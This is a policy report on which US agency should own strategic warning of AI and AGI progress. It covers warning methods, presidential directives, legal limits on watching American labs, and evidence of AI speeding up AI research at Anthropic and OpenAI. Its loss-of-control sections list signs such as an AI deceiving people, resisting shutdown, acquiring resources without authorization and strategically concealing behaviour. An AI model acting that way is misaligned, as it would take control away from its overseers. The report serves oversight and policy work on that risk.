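# Which US Agency Should Own Warning of Advanced AI and AGI Progress

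## What would it mean for one agency to own warning of AI progress?

Strategic warning is intelligence work that alerts leaders to a coming threat or major change early enough for them to act. The United States developed it after Pearl Harbor and in the early Cold War, when officials feared a surprise attack above all, and the military has since widened it to cover terrorism, failing states and new technology. Advanced AI is a recent addition. Leading companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A president would want to know if one of these companies was close to AGI, or if people were losing control of an AI system, while there was still time to decide what to do.

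At least four parts of the US government have a plausible claim to own warning of AI progress. Choosing among them depends on what warning means. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Johnathan Proctor (2024), an officer in the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, reports finding little agreement among the 18 organizations of the US intelligence community on how to define warning.

### What counts as a warning

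Grabo (2002), a career analyst, wrote the classic account of warning, *Anticipating Surprise*, which began as a classified textbook in the 1970s and drew on some twenty-five years of watching for signs of war. She separates strategic warning from tactical warning, which reaches a front-line commander or a radar operator once the attacking force is already moving. Strategic warning can come weeks or months earlier. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) cites one longer range of six months to two years.

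Under most definitions, someone has to communicate the warning, and it has to be timely and convincing. John Bird, a former national intelligence officer for warning, said that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." Warning too early also does damage, because leaders who hear repeated alarms about nothing stop listening. In *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), the Department of Defense defines warning as "a communication and acknowledgment of dangers," so an unread report does not qualify.

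Grabo uses Korea in 1950 to show that a correct judgement can achieve little. US forces detected Chinese troops in the country in late October. On November 15 the interagency committee responsible for judging enemy intentions gave what she considers substantial warning of a major intervention. When the Chinese offensive began on November 26, nobody had ordered the American advance to halt or prepared defenses. Grabo argues that one staff officer could have changed more by convincing General MacArthur than all the intelligence in Washington did.

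### Indications and warning, step by step

The method is called indications and warning. Analysts list the signs that should appear before an event, watch for them, and alert leaders when enough appear.

An agency that owned warning of AI progress would first have to choose which event to warn about. Cold War analysts could easily describe theirs as an attack by a known state on a known place. The agency would need to be somewhat specific too, because nobody can list the signs of an event they cannot describe.

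The next task is to list indicators. In Grabo's usage, an indicator is a step that the adversary must or may take before acting, such as calling up reservists, and an indication is evidence that the step is happening. Analysts derive indicators from logic and long precedent, the adversary's doctrine, and its behavior in its last real crisis. Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace observed behavior. There is no earlier case of AGI to study, so an AI list has to rely on logic and on how laboratories handled weaker models. A presentation for the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019) ranks indicators by how strongly they point to one particular future and by how early they appear. More than six months of notice permits a planned response, while one to three months permits only a quick tactical one.

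Someone needs to watch each indicator, and the people watching different indicators need to share what they find. During 1962, one group of US analysts followed the Soviet Union and Berlin while another followed Latin America. The two groups worked largely apart, and almost until the missiles were discovered in Cuba, they mostly failed to see that Soviet expectations about Berlin might be connected to Cuba. The same thing could happen if one office tracked Chinese chip purchases and another tested American models.

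Next the office sets a threshold, deciding in advance how much evidence is enough. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) gives an example for AI, a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the worrying behavior appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that converge, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Policymakers can follow the scale without technical training, but it is based on what has already gone wrong, so an office that waited for level 4 before going to the president would be warning after the harm had occurred.

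Once a threshold is crossed, somebody still has to judge what the signs mean. Grabo writes that ticking items off a list has never produced a warning. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for three months. In 1956, by contrast, Moscow took only a few days to prepare before crushing the Hungarian revolt. The judgement therefore has to be a probability. Grabo also observes that in crisis after crisis, a minority scattered across all the agencies held the most accurate view, and that bringing in more people tended to weaken the judgement for the sake of unanimity. This is some support for a single accountable office over a committee, though Grabo spent most of her career on specialist warning staffs.

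The last step is delivering the warning, which analysts often do badly. An official who has time only for the first paragraph will miss a hint of danger deep in a long text. A warning that only describes a trend, such as "AI is advancing quickly," is also too weak. Chorev and Predd (2025) observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest form those forces would take.

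### Four jobs inside one word

"Owning" warning could mean any of four jobs. The first is to collect evidence from intercepts, test results, company disclosures and purchases of computing power. The second is to assess that evidence technically, which for AI means finding out whether a model can do what its makers or detractors claim. The third is to judge what the result means for the country and what is likely to follow, and the fourth is to tell leaders. Kritz (2024) divides intelligence work into planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination, and places indications and warning within analysis. For AI, it helps to split analysis into technical assessment and judgment of the consequences, because the people who can measure a model's skill at finding software flaws are rarely the people who can judge whether a rival will use that skill within six months.

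Agencies already divide the work this way. Under the Pentagon's directive, the NSA supplies signals intelligence and cybersecurity information, and the Defense Intelligence Agency manages collection. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate runs the network day to day and gives indications and warning to the secretary of defense. Congress can also ask an agency to do one job without the rest. In a November 2026 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop evaluation methods for defensive AI tools. An agency could do this kind of technical assessment very well without ever briefing a president.

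The warning owner is the one office accountable for making and delivering the warning judgement, no matter who gathers the evidence. It therefore doesn't need to have the best laboratory in government, or any laboratory. The risk in separating these jobs is that the owner may not understand the technical evidence it receives. That would repeat a failure Grabo found in crises, when the officials whose opinions carried most weight were often ignorant of important facts, sometimes facts that analysts just below them knew well.

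### What there is to warn about

A foreign laboratory's advance is the event closest to traditional warning work. *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission*, published by the Pentagon's news service, DVIDS, describes indications and warning as a process for detecting *foreign* developments, and a leap by a Chinese company fits that description. But *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that participants at a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol thought China was putting more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on frontier breakthroughs. An analyst using a list of signs modeled on American laboratories might therefore miss a rival that gained its advantage through wide use of good systems that are not at the frontier.

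The method is much less suited to an unreleased advance at an American laboratory. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators what the government would do if a leading company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the best 1% of human programmers. He also identified the underlying difficulty, which is that the government does not build this technology. The company in his hypothetical announces its model, but a company can also use a model for its own research before releasing it, or never release it, a practice known as internal deployment. The country would then undergo a major change with no adversary, no troop movements and perhaps no public sign.

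Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety group Apollo Research, describes three degrees of it. "Deviation" causes some harm but stays below the level that US agencies treat as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be. Warning is useless once the strict kind has begun, so an office would need to notice when deviations were becoming more serious. The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven behaviors to look for, including deceiving people, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without authorization. These signs appear in test records and the logs of running systems, which spies and satellites are poorly placed to collect, at least when the system is American.

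### Why AGI makes a poor target

An office ordered to "warn of AGI" would soon have to decide which definition of AGI to use. Mitre defines it as human-level or better intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The Federation of American Scientists defines it as the ability to do the broad majority of economically valuable cognitive tasks at a skilled human's level. The Washington Times (2025) uses a stricter definition, performance at least equal to people's across *all* cognitive domains. A model could meet Mitre's definition years before it met the newspaper's, so two careful analysts could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to alert the president.

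AI progress is also gradual and, unlike an invasion, doesn't happen on a particular date. Some abilities arrive far ahead of others, and no single test shows when AI has reached AGI. John Beieler, then chief AI officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), told The Washington Times (2024) that no one was close to AGI, that machines seemed to have passed the old Turing test "quietly," and that his colleagues had no good, consistent way of measuring models across the board. Some models coded well and answered questions poorly, and others did the reverse.

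His estimate of the distance is now several generations of models old. A year later, in July 2025, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said only that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at the head of a "Super Intelligence Force," a name that refers to AI more advanced than AGI.

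Beieler's measurement problem is less dated. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* quotes ODNI guidance that identifies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, mainly by their scores on public benchmarks. Participants at the Capitol meeting thought such benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to watch for specific capabilities, namely automating a substantial part of research and development, working alone over long periods, and contributing seriously to military decisions. That approach seems better for a warning office because analysts can list the signs of each capability without first agreeing on what AGI is.

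### One indicator, from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, the event is that an American laboratory's AI begins to do most of the research behind its own successor, so new models arrive in weeks instead of months. One indicator is the share of week-long research tasks that the laboratory's internal agents finish without help, which is related to the research speed-up that outside evaluators have begun to measure. A government testing team tracks this share, which the company reports each month under an agreement. The warning office has set its threshold at 60% for two months in a row, plus one sign from a separate source.

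The figure is 64% in March and 67% in April, and the company has meanwhile moved much of its computing power from customers to its own researchers. The testers rerun a sample of tasks and find that the tasks have not become easier. The warning office considers more ordinary explanations, such as the company making its numbers look better for investors, and puts the chance of the event within six months at 70%. One analyst puts it at 30%, arguing that computing power limits the work more than ideas do, and the office reports the dissent. The head of the office then briefs the national security adviser in person, gives the judgement in the first sentence, names the decisions that cannot wait, such as protecting the model from theft, and makes sure that the adviser has understood. In May the head of the office returns with new figures.

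### Four candidates, three tests

The National Intelligence Council, part of ODNI, writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, including National Intelligence Estimates, which record dissents. Warning of AI progress could instead go to one of ODNI's mission centers, which coordinate the agencies' work on a single threat, such as terrorism.

The NSA's AI Security Center works with industry on protecting AI systems and on threats to and from them. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, gave the NSA a formal role in assessing models' cyber capabilities.

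CAISI is the AI testing center at NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST now calls it CAISSI. It evaluates models, sometimes before their release.

The Energy Department's laboratories include the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Under a bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025, the department might need to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI.

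The tests for each agency are technical depth, access to labs, and links to policymakers. Its own staff should be able to examine a frontier model, or at least tell a sound examination from a poor one. It needs a regular view of unreleased models and internal deployment, including in months when a company would rather not show them. It also needs a routine path to the president and the cabinet, and enough independence to bring them news they do not want, whether about a rival's success or about an American company they have praised. Access can weaken that independence where companies share information voluntarily, because the office with the best view inside them also has the most access to lose if it alarms the White House.

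## Which parts of the job has the government already assigned?

Since October 2024, the White House has publicly assigned much of this work, mostly collecting evidence and testing models, through two presidential memoranda and one policy plan. The second memorandum cancelled the first. Congress has added other duties, including some that explicitly concern AGI.

### Testing, divided by subject

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which President Biden signed on October 24, 2024, divided the testing of AI models among agencies, mostly according to the dangers each already understood. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, became the main point of contact for AI companies. It led unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for "system autonomy," roughly what a model can do without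 human direction. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to build classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department was responsible for testing for nuclear and radiological risks, and had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to plan classified chemical and biological testing together.

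All of this was technical assessment, and it mostly concerned American AI because it relied on companies volunteering their models. Two of the institute's tasks came close to measuring progress toward AGI. It had to develop or recommend ways to measure general ability in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning. It also had 180 days to test at least two unreleased frontier models, partly to see whether they could automate the development of other dangerous models. These tests would have given some sign of AI taking over AI research, but they were tied to public release, so a model kept for internal use could have gone untested.

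NSM-25 also required two technical agencies to report regularly to the president. The institute had to report at least once a year, through the national security adviser, on what its tests had found, whether any problems needed fixing and how good the test methods were. The Energy Department had to submit a similar assessment of nuclear risks and recommend whether to take corrective action. Both first reports were due on July 21, 2025. A yearly report is a poor way to deliver a warning that might be useful for only a few months, and these reports would have summarized test results without forecasting AI progress.

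ODNI and the National Security Council staff reviewed intelligence priorities to help agencies better spot foreign threats to the American AI industry, and ODNI had to list the ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. Neither task covered foreign laboratories' progress. The phrase "avoiding strategic surprise" appears once in the public text, as a benefit of American leadership in AI, and no agency had the job of avoiding such surprise.

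### Intelligence on foreign projects

President Trump revoked Biden's main AI executive order on his first day in office but left NSM-25 in force for another sixteen months. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Its assignments are "recommended policy actions," so they are weaker than a presidential directive.

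The plan recommended that five bodies work together to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that might affect national security: the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. Many items in the plan name a lead agency, but this one does not, so no single official would have been answerable if the five had missed a Chinese breakthrough.

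The plan also asked the Pentagon, with ODNI, to keep comparing how far US and rival national security establishments had adopted AI. This comparison assesses consequences, but only for armed forces and intelligence services. It leaves out the civilian industries where China may be putting more of its effort.

The government chose CAISI to lead technical assessment of both American and foreign AI. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to assess adversaries' systems, including their capabilities, their adoption and "the state of international AI competition." Assessing that competition goes well beyond testing. It is normally a job for intelligence analysts, and a measurement center would need their secret reporting to do it well.

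The White House reasoned that American models lead the world, so adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangers. If so, testing American models also gives early warning about foreign AI. It would give no warning if a foreign laboratory moved ahead or reached a dangerous capability by a different route.

Some smaller items in the plan would also produce evidence for a warning office. The Commerce Department was to work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers were diverting advanced chips, which would help in estimating a rival's computing power. A new research hub at the Labor Department was to plan for a range of effects AI might have on employment. If AGI is defined by economically valuable work, changes in employment might be one of the later signs that it had arrived. But the hub was meant to serve labor policy, and the plan did not connect it to the intelligence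 agencies.

### A lead for foreign AI, and less for American AI

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House called NSM-25 "outdated" and said it had slowed AI adoption and left agencies dependent on single vendors.

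NSPM-11 gives the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) the lead on foreign AI. The DNI must give priority to collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, from chips and data centers to models and applications, as well as on foreign uses of AI and foreign AI policies. The State Department plans how to share the findings with allies. The DNI therefore has the job of collection and at least part of the job of judging consequences. A director could reasonably read "analysis" to include warning, but NSPM-11 doesn't mention warning or AGI, and it specifies no events to watch for and no threshold.

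For American AI, the main task is security. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA's AI Security Center had until October 3, 2026 to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. One concern is distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by querying it repeatedly. The partners may share threat intelligence, vet employees, help guard data centers and run joint exercises in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Officials doing this work could learn a lot about what a company has built, but they have no duty to report how capable it has become.

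The Pentagon (through the NSA's director) and the DNI also had 120 days to propose standard methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum requires the AI that agencies adopt to be "controllable," meaning people can monitor and correct it. This requirement would not cover a company that was losing control of a model it had never sold to the government.

The secretary of commerce is not among the memorandum's fifteen addressees. When Trump rescinded NSM-25, he ended the yearly reports to the president from CAISI and the Energy Department. He also ended the rule that other agencies send CAISI their test results within 30 days. CAISI's tasks in the Action Plan remain, but they are only recommendations.

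Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) argues that the two June directives move the administration away from its earlier hands-off approach. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) emphasizes speed more. Klare is right that the administration now wants more testing, but the memorandum applies that testing to systems the government uses. It is a weaker basis for warning about American laboratories than the memorandum it replaced.

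### What Congress has passed and what it has proposed

The U.S. Congress included that year's intelligence authorization in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The authorization's AI subtitle has four sections, which cover security guidance, the intelligence agencies' own use of AI, rules for publicly available models on classified systems, and a ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's products on the agencies' systems. The first section requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the legal publication Lawfare. A separate section calls for a strategy on sharing intelligence about critical and emerging technologies.

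Lawmakers also ordered a National Intelligence Estimate on China's advances in biotechnology. The act's intelligence division lists no equivalent for AI.

The fiscal 2027 provisions were still proposals in August 2026, when the Senate bill was on the chamber's calendar. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the National Intelligence Council its most substantial AI task. The DNI, acting through the council, would have to send the president and the intelligence committees a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced AI technology or the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The assessment would have to cover how the spread of the technology could affect the American lead in frontier AI, especially over China and Russia. This task combines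 judging consequences with telling leaders, which the other assignments rarely do. But only an export application or a planned agreement would trigger it, so a sudden advance at a laboratory would not by itself require the council to report to the president.

The same bill would have the AI Security Center run a three-year pilot to share threat intelligence with AI developers that serve the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon. The center would also open a test-bed where outside researchers could examine companies' models before deployment, if the companies consented. The test-bed could produce technical evidence about American models, although its stated purpose is security research. The intelligence community's research agency would study what happens when a hostile AI system interacts directly with the intelligence agencies' systems, including the weaknesses that faster foreign AI development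 might expose.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposed China-Taiwan Strategic Warning Task Force, which the DNI and the Pentagon's intelligence chief would set up to coordinate indications and warning of Chinese military aggression against Taiwan. The bill's AI title proposes no similar body. Another section of the bill would limit the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which could make it harder to give an intelligence office responsibility for warning about wholly American AI developments.

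### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The fiscal 2026 defense act comes closest to assigning someone to watch for AGI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the provision, which required the defense secretary to set up the steering committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, several undersecretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

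The committee must analyze where AI models and related technologies are heading, over several time horizons, and whether they could lead to AGI. Its subjects include frontier models, software agents, new chip designs and computers modeled on the brain. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, analyze the threat from their use of it and develop ways to defend against that use. Its other duties concern how the Pentagon should evaluate and adopt systems that approach AGI, and how commanders could override them. Congress did not define AGI, as Lawfare points out, so the committee has to choose its own definition.

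These duties cover both American and foreign AI, and they include judging its consequences. The committee has several weaknesses as a warning system. It is required to meet only once every three months, and a laboratory could go through a whole generation of models between meetings. Its members all have other demanding jobs. The provision gives them no new access to AI companies. They must send a report to the congressional defense committees, but they are not required to alert the president. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027.

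The report is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. No findings appear to be public as of early December 2026. The report could help whichever office becomes responsible for warning, because a good account of the possible routes to AGI would provide many of the indicators that office needs to track.

A neighboring provision creates a team to assess AI models across the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the team's job as setting standards for the AI that the department develops and buys, including standards for performance, testing and security. The team does technical assessment for the department as a customer and has no duty to look for signs of a wider change.

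### No named owner

The table sets out the public assignments that bear on AI progress and remain in effect in December 2026.

| Job | Foreign AI | American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | DNI, under NSPM-11 | No general duty; companies share models voluntarily |
| Assess it technically | CAISI, as the Action Plan recommends | CAISI, as the Action Plan recommends; NSA for cyber capabilities |
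| Judge the consequences | DNI, in part; the Pentagon's committee, for defense | The Pentagon's committee, for defense |
| Tell leaders | No duty specific to AI; the DNI already advises the president on intelligence | No office |

No public directive or law assigns one office to assess AGI progress and warn about it. The DNI comes closest for foreign AI, because the DNI must analyze foreign threats and already advises the president, and so could deliver a warning without a new order. The gap is much wider for American AI. If CAISI's testers found that a company's agents were doing most of its AI research, none of these documents would require anyone to decide what that meant and tell the president. The DNI has moved closer to domestic AI policy since October as co-leader of the Super Intelligence Force.

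A classified assignment may exist. NSM-25 had a classified annex that dealt partly with adversaries' use of AI, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11 within 90 days, or by September 3, 2026. If that annex assigns warning, the assignment probably covers foreign AI, where the public text already gives the DNI the lead. CAISI is unlikely to get the job because its parent department was not an addressee. An agency assigned the job in secret would also have trouble getting evidence about American laboratories, because an engineer who saw something alarming at one would not know which office to call.

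## Who can lawfully see what is happening inside AI companies?

American companies build the most capable AI models known, and they don't release all of them. An office that warned of AI progress would therefore need to know what is happening inside those private companies. The intelligence agencies have the most experience of warning, but they exist to watch foreigners, and American laboratories are mostly off limits to them.

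### What outsiders miss

Outsiders have plenty of evidence about a released model, because customers use it and outside testers score it, but almost none about a model that a company keeps for its own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a recent example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the possibility that progress kept to its old pace apart from one jump, which someone who looked only at its public models could still argue. Including the latest internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9 times.

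The government's main arrangement for seeing models early depends on their release. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) lets a developer volunteer access to a "covered frontier model," one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This period doesn't begin for a model the company never plans to share.

### What the law forbids

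The CIA faces the clearest restriction. The National Security Act of 1947, as codified, gives the agency's director "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions," so the CIA cannot order a company to hand over test results. President Ford set up the Rockefeller Commission in 1975, after reports that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. Its *Legal Analysis* concluded that everything the CIA does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. A purely American advance in AI research would be hard to fit within that limit.

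*Executive Order 12333* (1981, amended 2008) governs all the intelligence agencies. They may collect, keep or share information about "United States persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, and only if the information belongs to one of the types that the order lists. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and any company incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify. The American subsidiary of a private Chinese AI company would also qualify if the Chinese government did not control it.

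One of those types is foreign intelligence, meaning information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or people. The FBI normally collects it inside the United States. Other agencies may do so when the intelligence is significant and they cannot get it another way, but not "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons." Because this limit depends on the agency's purpose, an agency tracking Chinese hackers could lawfully learn what they had stolen from an American laboratory, but could not track them to find out how good the laboratory's models were.

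The NSA may collect signals intelligence only for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes. The attorney general must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one before any agency uses a technique inside the country, such as a wiretap, that would need a warrant in a criminal case. A speedup in a company's research would not alone justify that finding.

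The order also restricts undercover work. Anyone acting for an intelligence agency must tell the appropriate people at an American organization about that role before joining, unless approved procedures allow otherwise and joining is essential to a lawful purpose. ODNI and the Energy Department's intelligence office may collect only openly or from public sources. The FBI has much stronger powers at home, but it needs a lawful ground to investigate, such as a suspected crime or a foreign spy, and training a very capable model is not a crime.

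### What the law allows

The same order permits agencies to collect information that is public or that "the person concerned" has agreed to give. An AI company can therefore choose to brief the NSA or ODNI on its unreleased models, but the agency would still need a reason connected to its mission to collect the information. A briefing on how Chinese spies might steal a model fits easily within the CIA's mission, while one on how fast the company's own research is moving fits less well.

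Agencies can also get access through contracts. The order lets them buy goods and services from private American companies, and they can ask for test results or notice of a major advance as a condition of the purchase. This works only with companies that want the business, and a contract for one model does not automatically cover its unreleased successor.

The most useful provision for a warning owner requires every department to give the DNI access to the information it holds that is relevant to national security, unless the law, the president or the attorney general excludes it. The DNI may also ask departments outside the intelligence community to collect or analyze information, and they must respond "to the greatest extent possible." The order defines national intelligence to include information gathered inside the United States on any matter bearing on national security. If the Commerce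 Department lawfully learned that a company's AI agents were doing most of its research, the DNI could ask the department for that evidence without collecting anything from the company.

Confidentiality promises could keep a warning office from using what companies show the government. Executive Order 14409, for example, makes companies' offers of access subject to conditions on use and nondisclosure. A company might let the NSA test a model for cyber skills but refuse to let the results go into an assessment of AI progress for the president. A warning office would need to settle with the company in advance how the results could be used.

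### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, showed in autumn 2026 how much an outsider can learn with a company's consent. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI usage. According to a passage of the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted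 access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment, though it used free AI tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. That number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

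The result depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to show much further improvement.

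METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Taken literally, that means Anthropic was moving at about twice its old pace and would have been moving at about 1.2 times that pace without the extra help from AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and had no controlled experiment to support it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers had seen "signs of life."

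This is good evidence for a warning office, and METR needed only about half a year of one person's work to produce it. The public version is much weaker. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A warning office would particularly want the last two, because they concern what happens next.

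Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a reasonable objection to publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one to showing it to a few cleared officials, who would not be training a rival model. Anthropic might still hesitate because the government, unlike METR, could respond by restricting the company.

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows what a reader can miss by seeing only the public version, which described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The numbers are close, but Anthropic had set an early-warning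 threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An official with the private report could have asked about that in August instead of waiting, as those relying on public sources had to, until the AP (2026) reported METR's finding on November 5.

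A company that consents to a review can also narrow it after it starts. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. A government team that relied on invitations would face the same risks.

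### What OpenAI chose to publish

Two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI released its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

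A warning office could use this as an indicator, and the longer tasks may be the more important series, since success on them nearly tripled. But the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give the agents, which would have raised the success rate even if the agents had not improved. To separate the two effects, an outsider would need the company's records to rerun the March tasks on the October agents.

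Other figures from OpenAI suggest heavy use of agents but are weak evidence of quality. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra.

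Anthropic uses a different measure. Its index estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind that estimate. The 26% of work led is not comparable with the 46% of tasks completed, so an office that wanted to know which company was further ahead would have to persuade both to use the same definition.

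OpenAI published its October figures by November 18, which is fast by the standards of government reporting. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Any agency may read these figures and statements because they are public. But the company decides what to count and when to publish, and it could stop publishing next year.

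### Which agency could have obtained these figures?

Several federal bodies could have asked for the information METR saw or the records behind OpenAI's numbers. The table shows how each could have done so.

| Body | Lawful route to the internal evidence | Could it have insisted? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | A voluntary briefing with a link to foreign intelligence | No |
| NSA | A voluntary offer from the company, mainly on cyber capabilities | No |
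| ODNI | An open request to the company, or a request to a department that already had the evidence | Not with the company; usually with the department |
| FBI | An investigation of a suspected crime or foreign spying | Only with grounds for an investigation |
| CAISI | Its agreements with developers | No |
| Energy Department laboratories | Joint work with AI companies | No |

Nearly all of these agencies would depend on a company's invitation, so the legal differences between them matter less than they first appear. A company is likely to invite whichever agency it trusts to keep its secrets and not to punish it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 has the head of an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST, decide which models are "covered". Some companies might prefer an agency that is used to keeping secrets, while others might worry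 about how their staff or foreign customers would react to an intelligence agency studying their unreleased models.

### Reports that go to the states

State laws now require AI companies to disclose some information that the federal government can only request. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models and puts its heaviest duties on the large ones. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models they may never release. According to the California Legislature, the summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

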